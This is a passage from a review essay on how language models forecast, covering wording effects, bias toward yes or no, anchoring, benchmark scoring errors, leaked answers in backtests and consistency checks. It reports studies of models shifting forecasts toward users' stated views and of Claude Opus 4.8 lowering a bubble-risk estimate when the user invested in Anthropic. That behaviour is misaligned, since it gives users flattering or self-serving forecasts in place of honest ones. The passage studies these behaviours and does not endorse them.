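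Schoenegger and colleagues collected one forecast for each combination of prompt, question and model. This design can't separate the effect of wording from noise on a single question, but an average over hundreds of forecasts contains little noise. On the same questions, the average forecast was 50% with the superforecasters' prompt and 38.4% with a prompt that combined base rates and frequencies, a gap far too large to be noise. Instructions can therefore raise or lower a model's forecasts in general, even if they rarely improve its accuracy.

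Individual forecasts also moved under instructions that had no average effect. With the warning about overconfidence, the change in squared error had a standard deviation of 0.070 across questions and models. Most of these forecasts were near 50%, where moving by one percentage point changes the squared error by about 0.01. Forecasts therefore typically moved by roughly 7 points with the warning, up on some questions and down on others. The temperature was zero for these models, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

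Changing the substance of a prompt's instructions can affect the results much more than swapping in a synonym. Collodel had a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt for the simulated traders, and ran each version five times. In its first revision, the second model told the traders to disagree more when the central bank's statement was ambiguous. On conferences not used to develop the prompt, the correlation with market volatility rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The next revision specified exactly how much they should disagree, and the correlation fell to 0.37.

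### "Will it happen?" and "Will it fail to happen?"

A model might lean toward agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Suppose its estimate is p, but it adds c to the probability of any event it is asked about. It then answers p + c when asked whether the event will happen and 1 − p + c when asked whether it won't. The two answers add up to 1 + 2c, so researchers can measure c without waiting for the outcome. Averaging the first answer with 1 minus the second cancels c and leaves p. In the earlier example, where the model gave 62% to a rate cut and 55% to no cut, c is 8.5 percentage points and p is 53.5%.

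A model might instead overestimate how often events happen, however the question is phrased. It might give 70% for a cut and 30% for no cut when the true chance of a cut is 50%. These answers add up to 100%, so the error can be detected only by comparing the model's forecasts on many questions with the outcomes.

The 2024 "silicon crowd" study by Schoenegger and colleagues gave an early sign that models lean toward yes. Li and colleagues recount that the study's 12 models together rivalled a human crowd on 31 Metaculus questions. The models' forecasts averaged more than 50%, although about as many questions resolved no as yes. With so few questions, a handful of misjudged ones could produce much of the gap.

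Later models don't all lean the same way. In Schoenegger and colleagues' 2025 study, the models' average forecasts in the second round ranged from 41.5% for o1 to 44.8% for Llama 3.1 405B. Such averages would be right if a little over 40% of the events happened, so they don't necessarily show a lean toward no. In Prophet Arena, answers to separate yes and no questions suggested some tendency to agree with whatever was asked, but GPT-5 showed almost no such tendency in its answers about the 2020 election.

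Research on other tasks also suggests that the direction depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models simple questions, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. The paper also cites *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested more than 37,000 question variations and found a lean toward no in English.

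The form of the negation matters too. In Hasan and colleagues' test, accuracy differed by as much as 64 percentage points between negations with the same meaning, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". Models can also overlook a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers only 29% to 63% of the time when a prompt was negated. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also made this mistake. The open models were less likely to change an answer they had been confident in. A forecaster that overlooked the negation would give the same probability, say 80%, to a rate cut and to no rate cut.

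### What the user believes

Phan and colleagues measured agreement with the user on seven forecasts, including whether people will land on Mars by 2040 and whether regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by then. They asked each question alone, with a line from a user in the field who expected the event, and with a line from one who doubted it. They measured each shift as a share of the distance available. If the average forecast is B with no hint, F with the believer's line and A with the skeptic's, all in percent, the shifts are

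(F − B) / (100 − B) toward the believer, and (B − A) / B toward the skeptic.

Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved their forecasts only 1% to 7% of the way toward 100% when the hint came from a believer, but 22% to 34% of the way toward 0% when it came from a skeptic. A forecast of 60% without a hint would rise to at most 63% with a believer's hint and fall to between 40% and 47% with a skeptic's. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved about half the distance in both directions, so its 60% would become roughly 80% or 30%.

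With 100 replies per wording, noise can't explain shifts of this size. But the researchers chose these seven questions because models' probabilities had moved in both directions on them in earlier tests, so typical questions may produce smaller shifts.

Some movement may be reasonable, because these users said they worked in the field. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as moving toward the user by more than the evidence justifies, and leaves open how much movement is right. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to isolate the excess by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with that of the same opinion from a third party. On the interest rate question, one prompt could include "I think they'll cut" and another "An analyst thinks they'll cut". If the two people are equally well informed, any extra movement toward the user is sycophancy.

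The source of information affects how far models move their probabilities. In the study of everyday situations, Jhang gave models the same new fact after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the hearsay version moved probabilities 2 to 9 percentage points less. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but hearsay also made some probabilities move in the wrong direction more often.

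Details about a user can change a forecast even when the user states no view. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, in prompts that said the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models did not similarly favor OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google. Betley and colleagues attribute Claude's shift to its own values, because the user had the same interest in a booming market in every version.

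Phan and colleagues found in early tests that mentioning a bet against AI companies also lowered every model's estimate of the probability that the bubble would burst. This user would profit if it did, so agreement with the user doesn't fully explain the result.

### Supplied numbers and round numbers

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a test that gives a model the same number in two ways, as the output of a random number generator and as a figure from a reliable source. A model should ignore the first and may reasonably use the second. Applied to forecasts, the size of the effect would be

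(forecast after the high number − forecast after the low number) / (high number − low number).

If a model gives a probability of 65% after seeing a random 80 and 53% after seeing a random 20, its forecasts differ by 12 points and the random numbers by 60, so the score is 12/60, or 0.2. The score would be 0 if the random number had no effect on the forecast and 1 if the model copied the number.

Jhang's review of earlier work describes conflicting results. One study found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models move toward it even when they are right. Most of this evidence concerns quantities or prices. If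 it carries over to forecasts, they may be especially prone to anchoring, because models are often unsure about the future. The user's "gut feeling" of around 70% that disrupted GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts fits that expectation. Warning models about anchoring didn't help in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, where it changed the Brier score by only 0.001.

The number forecasters most often give a model is a market price, which is evidence as well as an anchor. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input for questions from forecasting platforms. A model can still use the price badly. On one set of ForecastBench questions, according to *AIA Forecaster*, the market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model from an earlier study saw that price and scored 0.109, worse than if it had copied the price. The AIA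 Forecaster agent also saw the price and scored 0.075. Instructions on using the price may help. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found better calibration when models treated the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate, though only on bets about which words executives would say on earnings calls.

Language models' preference for multiples of five does little harm to accuracy by itself. Rounding to the nearest multiple of w adds an error with a variance of about w²/12, so rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points adds only 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 10 adds 0.0008. Rounding can do more harm near the ends of the scale, where rounding 2% down to 0% risks an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The small effect elsewhere may be why warning models against round numbers helped so little in Schoenegger and colleagues' study.

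Rounding, however, complicates tests of wording. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, a rise in its underlying estimate from 62.4% to 62.6% moves its answer from 60% to 65%, while a rise from 63% to 67% leaves the answer at 65%. Averaging repeated runs reduces this problem when noise spreads the answers over several round numbers.

### Why added news is different

News can change a forecast far more than a paraphrase does, but it can add relevant information as well as change the framing. A good forecaster should respond to that information, so only the outcomes can show whether the change improved the forecast.

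In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared forecasts made with and without news on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature zero. In the news condition, each model saw up to ten snippets published before the question was created. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no predictions that were correct, averaged across all four models and then for GPT-5 alone.

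| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

News helped on finance and sports and hurt on technology and entertainment, but GPT-5 was never less accurate with news. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a 4-point difference in GPT-5's accuracy is a single question.

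The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret because the prompt asked for a yes or no and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which could mean confidence in yes or confidence in the answer given. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news, yet had a Brier score of 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as its answer, the squared error could not have exceeded 0.25 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong one, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the confidence figures must therefore have been scored as the wrong probability. The prompt's wording can affect the score in this way because a "no" with confidence 0.85 could mean either an 85% or a 15% chance of yes.

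Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned correct predictions into wrong ones. In one, a model gave too much weight to the latest headlines. It predicted without news that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but reversed its prediction after reading about record highs. In another, a model treated rumours as facts, as when headlines about possible tariff increases led it to predict tariffs on China above 150%.

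The remaining kind of failure is closest to a wording effect, because the news changed how the model interpreted the question. One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model treated MATS as an academic programme and correctly predicted yes. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Given these results, the model treated the question as one about truck exhibitors and answered no.

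## Whether measured overconfidence belongs to the model or to the test

Karkar and Chopra's prompt was unclear about what "confidence" meant, so some right answers counted as bad forecasts. A similar problem probably inflated some of the most striking evidence that language models are overconfident about the future, which comes from the KalshiBench benchmark.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the Kalshi exchange. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, which Nel took as the latest training cutoff among the models, and 40% resolved yes. The models received each question with its resolution rules.

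The models were right on 64% to 69% of the questions, but their ECEs ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always states the base rate. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning and wrote far more text than any other model. Nel therefore concluded that more reasoning harms calibration, perhaps because a model keeps finding arguments for its first guess. The finding by He and colleagues that reasoning pushes beliefs further in the direction they already lean makes this plausible.

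But the five models come from five companies, and the study never compared the same model at different levels of reasoning. The paper's tables also suggest that the scoring misread many answers.

### Confidence in what?

The prompt asked for a yes or no, and then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that assigns an event a 10% probability should therefore answer "no" and write 10. If it interprets "confidence" as confidence in its own answer, it will write 90, and the scoring will treat this as a 90% forecast that the event will happen.

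GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it almost always reported confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of the event. Its numbers averaged 79.8%, while 40.3% of the events happened. The difference equals the published expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395. A fairer comparison is between GPT-5.2's average confidence in its answers, 80.1%, and the share that were right, 65.3%, a gap of about 15 points.

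The same count is possible for the other models. The table's average confidence treats both 10 and 90 as 90% confidence, so it doesn't depend on how a model interpreted the request, provided the model's number never contradicted its answer.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 4.5 |
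| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7 | 65.7 | 16.0 |

Claude seems to have followed the instruction nearly every time. DeepSeek usually didn't, and Kimi and Qwen apparently switched between the two readings. Much of the difference in published ECE may therefore come from how the models interpreted one line of the prompt.

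On this reading, GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst of the five. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning models still have the three largest gaps, so reasoning might worsen calibration, but the five models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5 with high reasoning was among the better-calibrated models, although it had access to market prices there.

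The tables also allow a rough estimate of the corrected Brier scores. If c is a model's confidence in its answer and r is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = average of c² − 2 × average of cr + average of r.

For GPT-5.2, this comes to about 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 = 0.247, compared with the published 0.433. The same method gives about 0.22 for Claude and DeepSeek, 0.24 for Kimi and 0.26 for Qwen. Always stating the base rate scores 0.24, so by this method DeepSeek would beat it too.

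Finding the size of the error would require rescoring the raw answers, because the tables don't show which number went with which yes or no. A corrected ECE would be at least as large as the gaps in the table, since overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another in those gaps. Nel recommends correcting models' numbers with a fitted formula such as Platt scaling, but a formula fitted to misread answers would adjust for the misreading instead of the models' own miscalibration.

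Some of the overconfidence certainly belongs to the models. A number below 10 can only sensibly be read as the probability that the event will happen, because nobody choosing between two answers would pick one and give it less than a 10% chance. The five models gave such numbers in 158 forecasts. If those numbers were calibrated, the event would have happened in about 7 of the forecasts, but it happened in 45, of which 26 were Qwen's. Several models may have missed the same events, so this is weaker evidence than 158 separate questions would provide, but the gap is very large.

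Asking a model for an answer first may also raise its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this on quiz questions by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or the user's. A prompt that asks only for a probability avoids both problems.

### A larger test without the yes or no

Li and colleagues used such a prompt on 3,000 Polymarket questions, and four Claude models modestly beat the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B's Brier score of 0.210 was too close to the base rate's 0.216 to distinguish the two.

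To compare two models, the researchers subtracted one model's squared error from the other's on each question and averaged the differences. A hard question raises both errors, so much of its effect cancels out. In the table, a negative difference means the larger or newer model did better.

| Comparison | Difference in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |
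| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |

Neither newer Claude model forecast better than its predecessor, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse.

The study also split Opus's Brier score of 0.193 into a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. If the gap between forecast and frequency were the same at every forecast level, a reliability of 0.012 would mean a gap of about 11 percentage points (√0.012). That is a substantial calibration error, though the split doesn't show whether Opus was too confident or too cautious. Removing the error would only lower the score to 0.181, so Opus's bigger weakness was its limited ability to tell which events would happen.

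These scores come from questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The paper treats that date as later than the models' training, although it lists cutoffs after it for three of the four Claude models. Sonnet 4.6's listed cutoff is January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 questions resolved before then. It could have learned those answers in training, but it did no better than Sonnet 4.5, so any leak had little visible effect.

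### Answers learned in training

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so many researchers run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may have information about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, November 15. This could have been a guess, because reports of a possible visit were already circulating in October.

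Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull toward the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is the strength of the leak. This multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)², so a half-strength leak removes three quarters of it.

The formula also implies that a leak of this kind can hide overconfidence or make a model look underconfident, but can't explain why a model looks overconfident. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, and a half-strength leak then moves every forecast halfway to the outcome. The 60 events that happen get 80%, and the 40 that don't get 30%. The Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.06, but the model now looks very underconfident, because every event given 80% happens and no event given 30% does.

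Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model scores better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older half. Models know more about the period just after their training data ends than about later periods. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions, however many, cannot separate this effect from a leak without an outside reference, such as a comparable model with a different cutoff.

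They then planted leaks to test better methods. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's versions revealed the outcomes. One revealing document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

These methods found one sign of a leak in real models. GPT-5.5's advantage over the real-time forecasts of earlier GPT-5 models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions came before that date. Comparisons of four leading models with models from other companies found no significant drop at their own cutoffs, but would probably have missed leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

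### Answers found by searching

An agent in a backtest can also find the answer online. Researchers often try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 resolved questions and found that filtered searches returned at least one page revealing the answer for 41% of them on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

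One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose web page now displayed a headline about a launch in December 2023.

The effect on scores was large. On 93 questions from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer. With no pages it scored 0.244, so the clean pages barely helped.

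Saving search results while a question is still open keeps them from revealing the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* every two days for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, using four search services. When they ran the same searches after the events, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. With the saved results, every model they tested was less accurate than the market. Switching a model to a different search service changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. An agent's score can therefore depend as much on its search service as on its model.

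### Borrowed market prices

Even in a live test, a model can appear well calibrated by copying a market price it was shown. ForecastBench's operators ran their own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports the results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

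The price also seems to improve calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had an ECE of 0.099 with the price and 0.170 with neither the price nor search. Search may account for part of that difference.

A model that copies market prices also copies their errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets are too close to 50%. A model that repeated those prices would appear underconfident about politics, regardless of the probabilities it would have given without them.

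*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports forecasts that four agents with web search made a day before each of the 104 matches. The outcomes each agent rated most likely happened more often than it predicted, so all four looked underconfident. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8.

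But the agents' probabilities for the first-listed team followed the betting odds almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and the odds were also too cautious. Favourites with an implied chance of about 62% won 78% of the time. The sample was also small. With 104 forecasts spread evenly over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.08. The apparent caution may therefore come from the odds, or from one tournament with few upsets. Schröder and colleagues checked the probabilities of all three outcomes for the same matches and found no consistent bias in either direction.

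### Which questions enter the test

Choosing questions after the events can give away answers even when no information about the outcomes leaks to the model. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another.

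Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A sensible forecaster would give this a tiny probability and score badly, while a model that had learned how such questions are written would predict yes.

Filtering by market price can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, to keep questions that were still uncertain. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to each of 100 events, and 95 of them happen. The market prices 80 of these events above 90%, and 79 of those happen. The filter removes them and leaves 20 events, of which 16 happen. The model's 95% forecasts now look overconfident because only 80% of the remaining events happen, although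 the forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the full set.

Scores also depend on the mix of subjects in the test. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. In Li and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, a difference several times larger than any between the Claude models. A test with more weather questions would give every Claude model a lower, and therefore better, score.

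Mistakes in recording outcomes hurt confident forecasters most. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. At a 3% error rate, events with a true chance of 99% would appear to happen only 96% of the time.

Models can also affect which questions are scored by refusing to answer some. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of quiz questions, counts each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that avoid hard questions look better than they are. Forecasting studies often leave refusals out.

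### Outcomes that move together

A calibration test assumes that surprises in different questions roughly cancel out, but one election or market crash can decide many questions at once. If n events each have a chance q, and every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the share that happens has a variance of

q(1 − q)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happen has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 between each pair of events raises it to 11 points, the same as for 17 independent events. A perfectly calibrated model could then easily look 10 points too confident or too cautious. KalshiBench's questions all resolved within 46 days, which makes some dependence between them likely.

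Questions about who will become pope are an extreme case. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives five leading cardinals a 10% chance each. Either one of the five wins and 20% of these forecasts come true, or none of them wins and 0% come true. The share can never be 10%, so even a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities will look miscalibrated after a single conclave.

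Dependence between questions can also reward overconfidence. A forecaster who treated the result of the 2024 American presidential election as certain, and based dozens of forecasts about 2025 on it, would do either very well or very badly. If many models are ranked, the top one may just have guessed the election correctly. Testing several models on the same questions doesn't solve this, because they tend to be wrong on the same ones. In Li and colleagues' study, the squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions.

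### What remains in the 2026 models

After allowing for these problems, the clearest fault is overconfidence about things that models can hardly predict. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested forecasts of whether a share price would fall, stay about level or rise over five days. The commercial models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.209 to 0.361, while Laya-Fin, whose forecasts stayed close to the base rates, had an ECE of 0.057.

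*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific results. Every model tested was overconfident on yes-or-no questions and on dates. Some, such as GPT-4o, leaned heavily toward answering no, while GPT-5.4 leaned toward yes. After the researchers corrected for these leanings, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was about 48% to 52%, no better than guessing. At that accuracy, any average confidence noticeably above 50% is overconfidence.

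Models can also overestimate what they will achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 9 of the conjectures, or 10%. Leaked answers and copied prices can't explain a gap that large. The estimates were still informative, since a resolved conjecture had a higher estimate than an unresolved one about 71% of the time.

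Excessive caution has much weaker support. The main example is the World Cup, where the odds were too cautious as well.

Some of the newest agents have done better against prediction markets. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave 287 questions dated July 1, 2026 to agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They blocked prediction-market sites and had another model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, remove web pages containing later information. The best agents had Brier scores of about 0.18. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, three of them scored slightly better than the market price. Tao and colleagues found that every model did worse than the market, but their models read saved search results, whereas these agents could choose what to look up.

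On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Wang and colleagues regard this as a weakness and trace some of the errors to agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements. But the figure alone is not evidence of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives one side of every question a 75% chance will also do worse than the constant forecast on a quarter of them, because the less likely side wins a quarter of the time.

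## Whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts about 2030 contradict each other without waiting to see what happens. If consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, this check could partly substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. It would also avoid the risk that answers have leaked to the model, since the events haven't happened yet.

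Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems for consistency once they outperform the people evaluating them. A human player can't tell whether a much stronger chess engine has valued a position correctly, but if the engine gives opposite valuations to two equivalent positions, at least one is wrong. They found a chess engine that did this. They also found that GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record.

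In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (December 2024, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), Paleka, Tramèr and other colleagues then tested whether more consistent forecasters have better Brier scores. They use "consistency" to cover both coherence and invariance to paraphrase.

### Ten checks

To compare consistency with accuracy, the researchers needed questions with known outcomes. They took 242 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. They also generated 2,621 questions from that summer's news articles and used 1,000 of those questions. Questions written from news mostly resolve yes, so the researchers had a language model create variants about other places or organisations. A model with web search then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%.

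GPT-4o combined these questions into logically related sets. For example, it could take one question about an American AI law and another about a Canadian AI policy, and write a third about whether both would happen. A language model rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another step rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship. The forecasters answered each question separately.

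| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
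| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to a rate cut and a 50% chance to the pound falling if the cut happens. To pass the conditional check, it must assign a 30% chance to both happening.

### Measuring a contradiction

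A forecaster that gives a probability of 48% in one run and 50% in the next is slightly inconsistent, but shouldn't be discarded for that. The researchers therefore used two measures that increase gradually with the size of the inconsistency.

The first is the profit a trader could guarantee, as in a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar limit this profit by capping the bettor's stake. Here the limit comes from a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that changes its prices as people trade with it. Someone who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

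Suppose a model gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The total profit is

ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) if the event happens, and

ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first profit and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives a guaranteed profit of

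V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 give a V of about 0.0001, because a gap one tenth as large yields about one hundredth of the profit.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but their V is about 0.057. An 89% chance that an event will happen implies an 11% chance that it won't, which is 11 times the stated 1%.

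The second measure, which the researchers call frequentist, allows for random error. Imagine a forecaster that runs a simulation of the world n times and reports how often each event happens. Its estimates would scatter around the true probability p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so even this forecaster would contradict itself slightly. For negation, the measure is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)),

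apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers set n to 400 and failed any set that scored above 0.129, a gap that chance would produce about 1% of the time. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail.

### What the 2024 models did

The study tested eight models, several both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the platform questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks by the profit measure. It failed only 24% of the "and" checks and 27% of the consequence checks, which accept a range of answers.

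Some of these failures may be due to instability. Near 50%, two answers fail the paraphrase check if they differ by about 10 percentage points. If repeated answers to one question had a standard deviation of 12 points, about 56% of pairs would fail from noise alone. The frequentist measure doesn't allow for that much noise either, because the simulated forecaster's estimates scatter by at most 2.5 points.

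The next table compares forecasters' inconsistency, by the profit measure, with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, because including very poor ones would have favoured their hypothesis. The last column gives the result for someone who answers 50% to every question.

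| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
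| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |

Consistency on the conditional check had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.92. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were slightly less accurate, but that correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance, since it comes from only 12 forecasters and its 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.27. The 0.92 is much harder to attribute to chance, although it is the highest of ten results and some of the 14 forecasters behind it were the same model with a different prompt.

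The researchers acknowledge that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It would pass seven of the ten checks in total and fail the three with the highest correlations on the news questions. Consistency may therefore be a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't achieve it just by hedging. The platform questions support this less strongly, because one of those three, the "but" check, had a correlation of only 0.20 there.

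### Better models may be better at everything

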